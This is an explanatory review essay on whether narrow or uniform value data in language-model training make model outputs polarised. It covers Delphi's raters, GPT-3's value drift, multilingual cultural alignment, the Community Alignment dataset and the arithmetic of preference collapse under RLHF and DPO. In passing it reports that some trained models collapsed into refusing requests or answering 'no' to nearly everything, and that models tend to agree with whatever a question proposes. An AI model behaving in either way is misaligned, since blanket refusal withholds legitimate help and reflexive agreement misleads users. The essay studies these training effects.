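# Narrow and diverse value data in AI training, and whether uniform inputs produce polarised outputs

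## The claim, and four things "polarised" can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what to say about right and wrong from material their developers select. This includes text from the web, example answers, people's ratings of answers and, at some companies, written principles. All of this is *value data*, meaning any training material that teaches a model which answers are good.

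The writers, raters and companies behind a model's value data may largely share one outlook, which would make the data homogeneous. Some researchers argue that homogeneous data does more than bias a model towards that outlook. Their strongest claim is that the model becomes polarised, meaning that it expresses the shared view more uniformly or more forcefully than the people it learned from, and that it would not have done so if those people had disagreed with one another. The proposed remedy is diverse data, and this argument is part of the case for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that serve people whose values differ.

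Published versions of the claim are usually looser. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the models that score answers during training, says in half a sentence that language models show leanings "that reinforce polarizations in the training data". *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of how varied models' output is, describes values homogenised towards those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and attributes this partly to skewed training data. Reinforcing a division and reducing one are opposite effects, so the claim's meaning depends heavily on which of them "polarised" refers to.

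### Where values enter training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, digitised books and computer code as the traditional sources. This text expresses many values, although nobody chose most of it for that reason.

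The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers usually start with example answers for the model to imitate, some written by people and a growing share by other models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from two open families through fine-tuning, asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. They found that the example answers set most of the values the models ended up with, even when nobody had assembled the examples to teach values. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, and models trained on it became neutral. In Alpaca, a set written by a model, 67% took the supportive side of the issue, and models trained on it became more supportive.

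Developers then collect several candidate answers to each prompt, usually written by a model, and ask raters which they prefer. Both the candidates and the ratings are value data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model hardly ever drafts the religious answer, raters can't choose it, and the ratings won't reflect the people who wanted it.

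Two methods use ratings to shape a language model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers raters will choose. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model.

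These comparisons usually record only which answer won. Suppose a rater's view is at 7 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 10, and she has to choose between an answer at 4 and an answer at 9. She picks the 9 because it is closer to her view, but the record shows only that the stronger answer won. Raters with moderate views could in this way train a model to express more extreme views than their own.

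Written principles affect models through the other training stages. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a "constitution" of values for its models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, to generate data and to rank responses. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also describes experiments in which models learn from documents that other models wrote, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. This puts chosen values into material that resembles pretraining data.

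### Four outcomes and one example

Public opinion researchers struggled with the word "polarisation" well before language models existed. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, separated nine senses of it, each with its own measure, and argued that for any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. Survey data support this. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, ranked 137 countries by how widely opinion on social questions is spread and by how far it forms two separate peaks. The two rankings were weakly negatively correlated (−0.31). Their measure of peaks is unreliable because it depends heavily on how many questions each respondent answered, but the mismatch remained when they calculated it another way. They also found that a country's average position is a poor predictor of how divided it is.

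"Polarised" can describe four different outcomes in language models. A model has a *lean* when its average answer falls to one side of the average in the chosen comparison population. It shows *concentration* when it gives one view far more often than the people it learned from hold it, and *extremity* when its answers are nearer the ends of the scale than theirs. *Division* means that answers split into two opposed clusters across models, across the personas a model can adopt, or across its users.

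Take an invented case. A developer asks 100 raters how far they agree, from 0 to 10, that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Fifty answer 7, forty answer 6 and ten answer 3. Their average is 6.2, while the country as a whole averages 5. The developer trains a model on value data from these raters and then puts the same question to it 100 times, under various personas. The replies can vary even without the personas, because a model picks its words partly by chance. (Researchers do the same on a larger scale: Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, collected 2,160 answers from each model to every one of 239 policy statements.)

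| Result | The 100 answers | Average | Average distance from the midpoint, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | 10 at 3, 40 at 6, 50 at 7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Lean | 10 at 2, 40 at 5, 50 at 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Concentration | 3 at 6, 97 at 7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Extremity | 60 at 9, 40 at 10 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Division | 35 at 1, 65 at 9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The baseline for testing the claim is a model that copies its raters exactly. Such a model would still lean 1.2 points towards charging drivers, measured against the country, because of the raters the developer chose rather than anything training added. Even a solid finding that a model sits to the left or right of the national public is therefore no evidence that uniform data polarise. The lean in the table is a departure from the raters themselves. Every answer has moved down a point, which happens to bring the model closer to the country and to the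 middle of the scale.

Under concentration, the model answers 7 in 97 cases out of 100. That answer is not extreme, and half the raters hold it, but the views of the ten dissenters no longer appear. By the measures of Bramson and colleagues, the answers have become more polarised in coverage, because they occupy fewer points on the scale, and less polarised in dispersion, because they stray less from their average. Concentration is not obviously a fault, since any single rater would presumably give the same answer every time, but the model, unlike a single rater, answers millions of people.

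Uniform data alone do not easily produce extreme outputs. None of the raters answered 9 or 10, and data that agree on a mild view contain no strong view to copy, so something in the training has to push the model towards the extreme. The lopsided comparison between a 4 and a 9 is one possible cause. Some political scientists would not call the result polarisation. Bramson and colleagues note that Fiorina and Abrams, who study American opinion, do not count a build-up on only one side.

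Under division, the answers have exactly the same average as the raters' answers, so a researcher who published only averages would report a perfect copy. Division is probably what most people mean by "polarised", but it would be an odd result of inputs that agree. It could more plausibly arise if several groups, each with its own like-minded model, drifted apart. Psychologists have described a similar effect in discussions among like-minded people, which they call group polarisation.

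### What would establish the claim

A study would first have to measure the people who supplied the data, using the same questions and the same scale as for the model. A correlation is not enough. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training text and those of the models trained on it. The two are evidently related, but the correlation would be the same whether the models copied every stance faithfully or doubled it. The researchers also did not alter the data to see whether the models would change.

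The study would also need a matched model, with the same starting point, prompts and number of examples, but diverse sources. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) meets part of this requirement. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated answers from one shared pool, and the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives. Differences between the models can therefore be attributed to the raters. But the study compares one group with another, and testing the claim requires comparing one group with a mixture. The groups were also not very uniform, because a demographic label is a poor proxy for a shared outlook. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, liberals scored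 0.39 and conservatives 0.33 when judging how toxic an answer was.

Content is the hardest thing to control. If a model trained on uniformly strident answers becomes strident, the cause may be the stridency rather than the uniformity, and a mixed set of equally strident answers might have had the same effect. Bhatia and colleagues controlled for content by having a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained models with the supporting answer marked as preferred, then swapped the marks and trained again, so the text stayed identical and only the direction of preference changed. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance in a small Llama model by 0.53 when the marks favoured support, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the marks favoured opposition. PPO, a standard algorithm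 for RLHF, barely changed the model's stance in either case. The effect of one-sided ratings evidently depends on the algorithm and on the model's stance before training.

Both halves of that experiment were one-sided, though, so it isolates the effect of direction but does not test uniformity. A test of uniformity would train one model on raters clustered at 6 and 7, and another on raters spread from 3 to 10 with the same average and equally forceful prose. If the first model ended up further from the middle than its own raters and the second did not, uniformity would be the cause.

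### Sameness across models

Narrow data could also make different companies' models resemble one another. This is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*, a state in which many systems behave alike and so share the same gaps and errors. The metaphor comes from farming, where one pathogen can ruin a field of identical crops. Computer security researchers had long used it before *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presented a mathematical model of many decision-makers relying on one algorithm.

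In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement. This happens because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose errors have already shaped the first choice, whereas its own ranking would have been independent of those errors. The harm can occur without a sudden shock. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does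 not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare, though the question remains open for other models.

Zhang and colleagues applied the term to language models. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that expressed different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. The people's choices varied widely, but the models' English answers almost all favoured secular values and self-expression.

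A single model can be extreme, but monoculture requires a group of models that give the same answers. If all 21 models copied the invented raters faithfully, they would form a perfect monoculture in which no answer was stronger than 7. If one model answered 10 while the rest still matched the raters, that model would be extreme and the monoculture would no longer be perfect. Models that have converged on a question cannot also be in opposed camps on it, so evidence of monoculture, where it holds, is evidence against that kind of polarisation.

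## How narrow the inputs are: texts, raters and the answers they choose between

### Delphi and its raters

The worry that a few people's morals will end up in a widely used model goes back at least to Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Delphi reads a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The public sent it more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) said they taught it with examples instead of rules because people have not agreed on general moral principles and scientists should not pick them on everyone's behalf. They borrowed their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a researcher could put many moral cases to a variety of people and look for patterns in their judgements.

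The method needs judgements from a variety of people, which Delphi didn't have. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgements compiled from existing datasets, all produced by paid online workers. Of the 137 workers behind one of these, Social Chemistry, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Of the workers behind another, Moral Stories, 98.5% lived in the United States. *ETHICS*, a further source, came with no demographic information, and its makers had thrown out the examples on which workers disagreed, which removed some of the dissent before Delphi was trained. Some of the questions that Social Chemistry workers answered also required them to know the society in question. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an independent examination of Delphi, they marked how much cultural pressure they would expect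 and whether they assumed an act was legal, as well as whether it was good or bad.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi mostly reflects current social norms in the United States. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. But it rated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam without specific training, presumably because the underlying model had learned something about other cultures from its pretraining text.

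On test cases it had not seen, Delphi gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Those cases also came from the Norm Bank, so the score measures how well Delphi copied its raters. A model that copies this closely gets its lean from who its raters were, and nothing in the result suggests that training exaggerated it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, disputed the description of Delphi as a neutral record of what people think. It argued that a system that gives moral verdicts is already telling people what is right, and it questioned the project's data and claim to diversity.

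The Delphi team also tried to repair the data. They first asked Delphi whether each of 213 groups of people has each of 38 human rights. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and for people from places such as North Korea. The team then took 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about gender, race or religion, and had at least three workers check each answer. Where the workers disagreed, the team kept the conflicting labels. A version trained on the extra data denied rights in 0.68% of cases and did equally well on the original test. The new data evidently helped, but it differed from the old in subject, quantity and the inclusion of conflicting labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these.

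### GPT-3's accent

Delphi's narrowness came from its raters. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowness in pretraining text. In 2021 they tested an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had barely fine-tuned, so any values in its output probably came from its pretraining text. About 93% of that text was in English, and English words outnumbered Chinese ones by more than 900 to one.

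The team had ties to ten countries and spoke six languages between them. Each member chose texts from a culture they knew, such as laws, speeches and works of philosophy, looking for values that might clash with mainstream American ones. They asked GPT-3 to summarise each English text six times and each non-English text ten to twelve times, then discussed as a group whether the summaries had kept the original values.

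GPT-3's summaries often changed the values expressed in the original texts. Under an Australian firearms agreement, owning a gun is a privilege, conditional on public safety. One summary of it included a warning about the eventual confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill. GPT-3 turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. It preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated between many countries is less prone to this kind of drift, although a model might simply have seen more similar text.

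The study shows that such reversals happened, but does not reliably measure how often. The published cases are illustrations, and the researchers compare their method to beachcombing. Because they chose texts that departed from American values, they could not measure how often GPT-3 would have shifted an American text toward other values. OpenAI was also changing the model during the tests, and the original no longer exists, so nobody can repeat them. In addition, some English text comes from outside the United States.

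The firearms summary is much more strident than the agreement it summarises. English-language writing about guns varies widely, so uniform data does not readily explain the difference. That writing includes a great deal of campaign literature, which the summary resembles. The simpler explanation is that GPT-3 reproduced a kind of strident text that appeared many times in its training data.

### Whether more languages bring more cultures

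Developers have since trained models on many more languages. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that write a language well also absorb the values of its speakers, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. For comparison, they used two large international surveys of values to find the share of each population that favoured various propositions about work, family, religion and politics.

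The researchers asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down the replies. They did not ask for the model's own opinion, because models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. The prompt did not mention a country, so its language was the only cue. Another model then marked each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers checked how closely the ranking of topics by support matched the ranking in the real survey. Danish and Dutch made good test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country.

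In Google's Gemma family, the models that scored higher on language tests also came closer to local opinion in all four languages. In OpenAI's series, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, alignment with local opinion outside English stayed flat or declined slightly as language skills improved. The best predictor of cultural alignment was whether a model gave similar results when the researchers raised the same topic again. When they resampled the human survey data, the correlation between samples was 0.66 to 0.84, and every model scored below that range. Part of any apparent gain in cultural alignment may therefore be a drop in noise.

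Three models per family are few to draw a trend from, and later models have long since replaced all six. Opinion is also quite similar across the countries the study compares, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so it is hard to tell a Danish profile from an American one. The study does establish that better skills in a language do not reliably bring a model closer to the opinions of the people who speak it.

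### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues had people choose between chatbot answers directly, because surveys of general values do not show what people want from a chatbot. Someone who tells a pollster that God is important in their life may or may not want a chatbot to mention religion when they ask for a packing list. For the study, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each national population on age, gender, education and region.

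The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast or for help in talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with four short answers, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 model. One was Llama's default answer. For the other three, the researchers had Llama write a batch of answers to their specifications, then picked two by hand from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose a favourite answer to each.

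For 70% of the prompts, the values came from the work of Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that two dimensions account for much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. The first runs from *traditional* values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to *secular-rational* ones. The second runs from *survival* values (putting economic and physical security first) to *self-expression* values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions.

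A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores. In every country, people's positions spread widely around the balanced middle, with a single peak and no opposed camps. The countries hardly differed from one another, perhaps because the prompts had so little to do with politics. Nearly all the disagreement was between people in the same country, so recruiting raters from more countries would not by itself have captured it.

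The 21 models gave free-form answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. The researchers converted these judgments into the same 0-to-1 scores and averaged them over all the prompts, repeating the process 20 times for each model. In English, almost every score fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive corner.

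The study's best-known figure is that these answers match only 41% of human preference scores. To get it, the researchers took the lowest score any model had reached on the secular-rational dimension and the lowest on the self-expression dimension, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. With invented minimums of 0.6 and 0.7, a person at 0.8 and 0.9 would count as matched, but a person at 0.8 and 0.5 would not. The figure describes people's average positions, so it does not mean that people would reject a model's answer 59% of the time.

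The count overstates how well the models match people in two ways. One unusually traditional result lowers the threshold for all 21 models, and someone who chose the secular answer every time counts as matched even if no model is that consistent. But each person saw only about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, and the main analysis drops every case in which they chose Llama's default answer, as Americans did 61% of the time. The typical American's position therefore rests on five or six choices, divided between two dimensions. With so few choices, someone with no firm leaning could easily score far from the middle, whereas a model's score averages dozens of answers and is bound to vary less. This must explain some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models, and the 41% could rise or fall with more prompts per person. The gap between the centre of the human scores and the models'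 position is much less affected.

People chose the default answer, one of four, more often than the 25% expected by chance: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so people often had two answers of that kind to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. The researchers therefore had good reason to leave these choices out. When they put them back in, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular, and many people in each country remained on the survival side. Even so, many people evidently liked what the model wrote unprompted, either for its values or because it was a better answer.

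### Which outcomes the survey shows

The models' answers are, on average, more secular and more self-expressive than the public's choices. They are also concentrated. When the researchers drew four answers from a model for the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer, although people often chose such answers. This evidence is stronger than the 41% because it doesn't depend on averaging a handful of choices per person.

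However, writers and raters trained these models, not the general public. The study has no data on those writers and raters, and if they were as secular as the models, the models may only have copied their views.

The scoring could not, however, detect how extreme an answer was. The judge chose the more secular of two answers, and could declare a tie only if it found both equally likely to be the right choice. An answer slightly more secular than the balanced one therefore scored 1, just as a strongly secular one would have. A model with a high average gives answers on the secular side most of the time, but they may never be far from the middle. Later sections cover studies that compare the strength of models' moral judgements with people's. The English answers also show no sign of division, since they form one cluster.

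The judge also made mistakes. On the hand-picked answers, whose values the researchers already knew, it was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension, depending on the language. Those answers were short and chosen to be distinct, so the models' free answers were probably harder to classify. Random errors would pull a model's score towards the middle. A systematic bias, such as rating longer answers as more self-expressive, could have moved all 21 models in the same direction, and the judge's accuracy on the hand-picked answers would not reveal it.

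The pattern weakens outside English. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stay in the same corner but spread out more. In Hindi, some move towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce an essay on why Wikipedia matters, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. So at least some models can produce the less common values but don't do so by default in English. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, several generations behind those of late 2026.

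The choice of dimensions also affects how varied people appear. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, participants judged answers and wrote their own, and the researchers then prioritised the two dimensions on which preferences differed most. This suited their aim of showing that models miss even well-known disagreements. People may differ less on other questions, and the models may be closer to their preferences there.

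### Why diverse raters are not enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that hiring raters who represent the whole public would not be enough on its own. Their example of the grieving user, who may want a religious or a secular reply, shows how much this would miss. Usually, a model drafts up to four replies independently and a rater picks the best.

If each draft has the same chance *p* of being religious, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. For this to equal 15%, the average the study found for traditional values, *p* has to be about 4%. Now suppose that 1,000 raters see one set each, and that exactly half of them would like a religious reply:

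- In 150 sets, at least one draft is religious. About 75 of these go to raters who want such a reply and choose it, and about 75 to raters who pass it over.
- In the other 850 sets, every draft is secular. About 425 of these go to raters who wanted a religious reply. They pick the draft that is warmest or clearest, and the record shows a person choosing a secular reply.

The raters here are evenly split, but 85% of their choices contain no information about what divides them. A developer who trains one model on the pooled data will find only 75 choices that favour religious replies, and 75 others cancel them out. A developer who wants to build a separate model for religious users has only those 75 useful examples from 500 people. Training also starts from a model that already favours secular replies, and preference training can enlarge an existing majority.

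Using more models to write the drafts helps little if they all write similar ones. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters each choice of word, does not reliably help either. The researchers found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values, presumably because a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

### Drafting answers that differ

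Their solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, which drafts the answers together so that once a set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. They use a single instruction that asks a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values", without mentioning religion, security or any other particular value. On the 60 prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

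In one test prompt, a user who is putting off work wants to chat. Four independent drafts from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four drafts together, one offered company, one proposed talking through the task, one recommended just five minutes of work, and one said that life is about more than productivity. A rater's choice among these four gives some evidence of what that rater prefers.

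To test whether this improves training, the researchers used PRISM, a public dataset from 2024 in which 1,500 people talked to models, often about values, and chose between their answers. They considered it the most diverse of its kind then available. They kept its opening prompts, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent drafts from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from an earlier collection of 21 models, and negatively correlated drafts from Llama 3.3.

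They did not use the choices of PRISM's participants. A GPT-4o judge chose instead, always taking the answer closest to one target value, like a rater with a single fixed preference. The researchers then tried four ways of teaching that preference to two Llama models:

- putting ten examples of preferred answers into the prompt;
- fine-tuning on the preferred answers;
- DPO, after fine-tuning;
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

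Success meant that the same judge found the trained model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's. A rate of 50% means that training had no effect. The results for DPO on the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, are typical:

| Target value | Independent drafts, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated drafts, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
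| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model that drafts answers together therefore worked better than 21 that draft them separately. The judge's accuracy matters less here than in the survey, because the same judge picked the training answers and marked the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension. The experiment tests whether a model can learn that judge's preference, whatever it is, and models trained on similar drafts mostly could not.

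The researchers slightly overstate their results when they report improvements for every method and value. When they steered the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt, the negatively correlated drafts gave 43% and PRISM's original answers 49%. The GRPO comparison is also not quite fair. Some models trained on the independent drafts collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to nearly everything. To prevent this, the researchers often raised the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference model but also leaves it less room to learn the target value. The figures in the table do not have this problem because they are for DPO on the smaller model, where the researchers kept the penalty the same throughout.

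The experiment complicates the claim that uniform data polarise a model, because similar drafts limited the effect of like-minded raters. One judge with one preference made every choice, so the simulated raters were completely uniform. Their ratings hardly moved the model when the drafts were alike, but moved it a long way towards the target when the drafts varied. Varied drafts let a developer learn what raters want, and if the raters all want the same thing, the model will learn that. The experiment did not include a mixed group of raters, so it can't show whether diversity among them would have kept the model nearer the middle.

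### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with human raters from the same five countries. They compared it with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's influential dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
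| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH is narrower than the table suggests, because 28 of its 115 raters supplied most of the comparisons. It also doesn't record who made which choice, so researchers can't use it to look for disagreement between raters. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how opinion divides on a single question. Raters also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. In the opening round of each conversation, three of the four answers were negatively correlated drafts and the fourth was Llama's default. In later rounds, all four were negatively correlated drafts.

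Recruiting a representative group was difficult even for a well-funded team that paid raters $28 to $90 an hour. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions and explanations were in English, which excluded anyone who couldn't read and write it. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. The researchers ran a second round to fill the gaps, then selected 2,215 people who match their countries fairly well on age, gender and ethnicity, but they gave up on matching education. In the full American group, 42% had at least begun a graduate degree.

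The researchers recorded raters' political views but did not try to balance them. Among the American raters, 33% placed themselves on the left and 17% on the right, with the rest in the centre or unwilling to use such labels. In Italy the left outnumbered the right by three to one, and in the balanced Italian subset by more than two to one. The prompts the researchers supplied avoided politics, although raters could raise it in their own conversations. Community Alignment draws on far more people and languages than its predecessors and gives raters a real choice of answers, but its raters still lean to one side on politics, which is what people most often have in mind when they call a model polarised.

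## How preference training turns a majority into near unanimity

The raters behind Community Alignment often disagree, so a developer who trains one model on their choices has to combine conflicting preferences. Standard preference training exaggerates the majority's share. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, RLHF and DPO at their usual settings train toward a model that gives that answer about 99.9999% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this in a few lines. The proof does not assume that the raters are alike, so it applies equally to mixed and narrow panels.

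### From choices to rewards

Call the two answers A and B, and let *p* be the share of raters who prefer A. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*(A) and *r*(B). Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of choosing A depend only on the gap between the scores:

*p* = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Here e is the constant 2.718. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted share matches the real one. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap:

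*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the raters' odds in favour of A, and ln is the natural logarithm. An 80-20 split gives odds of 4 to 1 and a reward gap of about 1.39, while an even split gives a gap of zero. At this stage the method has lost no information about the split, since anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 80% from it.

The next step trains the language model to earn as much reward as it can, minus a KL penalty. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. At the best achievable balance, moving a little more probability from B to A no longer pays. The gain from such a move is the reward gap. Its cost is β times the amount by which the log odds of A over B already exceed the reference model's. Setting gain equal to cost gives the result:

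trained odds = reference odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

The trained odds are the chance that the trained model gives A divided by the chance that it gives B, and the reference odds are the same ratio before preference training. DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

### The arithmetic of a divided panel

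Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. The trained model would then give A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At the usual settings, a model gives both answers regularly only if raters are almost evenly split. For B to make up at least a tenth of the answers, support for A has to stay below about 55.5% at β = 0.1, and below about 50.5% at β = 0.01. Diverse raters alone therefore do not prevent concentration. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative panel, fit the reward model without error, and still end up with a model that hardly ever gives the answer preferred by a 40% minority.

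A narrow panel makes the starting split more lopsided. Suppose 60% of the public prefer A, but 80% of the developer's raters do. At β = 0.1, a model trained on the public's choices would give B in 1.7% of its answers, and one trained on the narrow panel's choices would give B about once in a million answers. Few users would notice the difference, because B is rare either way. The choice of raters matters much more when it changes which side has the majority. If only 45% of the public prefer A, a model trained on a representative panel's choices would give A 12% of the time, while one trained on the narrow panel's choices would still give A almost every time.

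The reward gap also grows without limit as raters approach unanimity. It is 2.2 when 90% agree, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At full agreement it is infinite, and no finite penalty can keep the model near its reference. This matters in practice because datasets such as HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so every comparison looks unanimous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, describes DPO as prone to overfitting in such cases. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, sets a finite target for the gap, but in the survey's version of IPO, an 80-20 split at β = 0.1 still ends at about 99.8% for the majority.

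When there are more than two possible answers, a view can dominate the model's output without majority support. Slocum and colleagues extended their result to this case, assuming that a single set of scores can reproduce all the raters' choices. In their example survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With even reference odds and β = 0.1, the minimum wage would make up 99.996% of the model's answers. If one option had 28% support and three rivals had 24% each, the leading option would make up 61% of answers at β = 0.1 and almost all of them at β = 0.01.

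The formula does not depend on how strong an answer is, so amplification alone does not make a model extreme, but it does magnify the effect of a lopsided comparison. If the 100 invented raters who judged road charges had to choose between an answer at 2 and an answer at 9, 90 of them would find 9 closer to their view. The trained model would answer 9 almost every time, even though a large majority of the raters would have preferred an answer at 7.

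### Preference collapse and the reference model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already described the near disappearance of minority views and named it *preference collapse*. It starts with training that has no penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, its reward is slightly higher, and a model that maximises reward will give that answer every time.

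Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with the reference model. Even at β = 1, where the formula does not exaggerate the raters' odds, it still multiplies them by the reference model's odds. If the reference model drafts a religious reply to a grieving user 4% of the time, and 80% of raters would prefer one, the trained model gives a religious reply only 14% of the time at β = 1 and 99.998% of the time at β = 0.1. Some value in between would give exactly 80%, but other questions would need other values. If the raters split evenly, the model stays at 4% whatever the value of β. Xiao and colleagues also showed that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family does not remove this inherited bias.

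Researchers tested how lopsided reference models are by drawing pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. The test compares particular wordings, and two long answers may differ enormously in probability but express the same opinion, so it does not show how often a minority view disappears.

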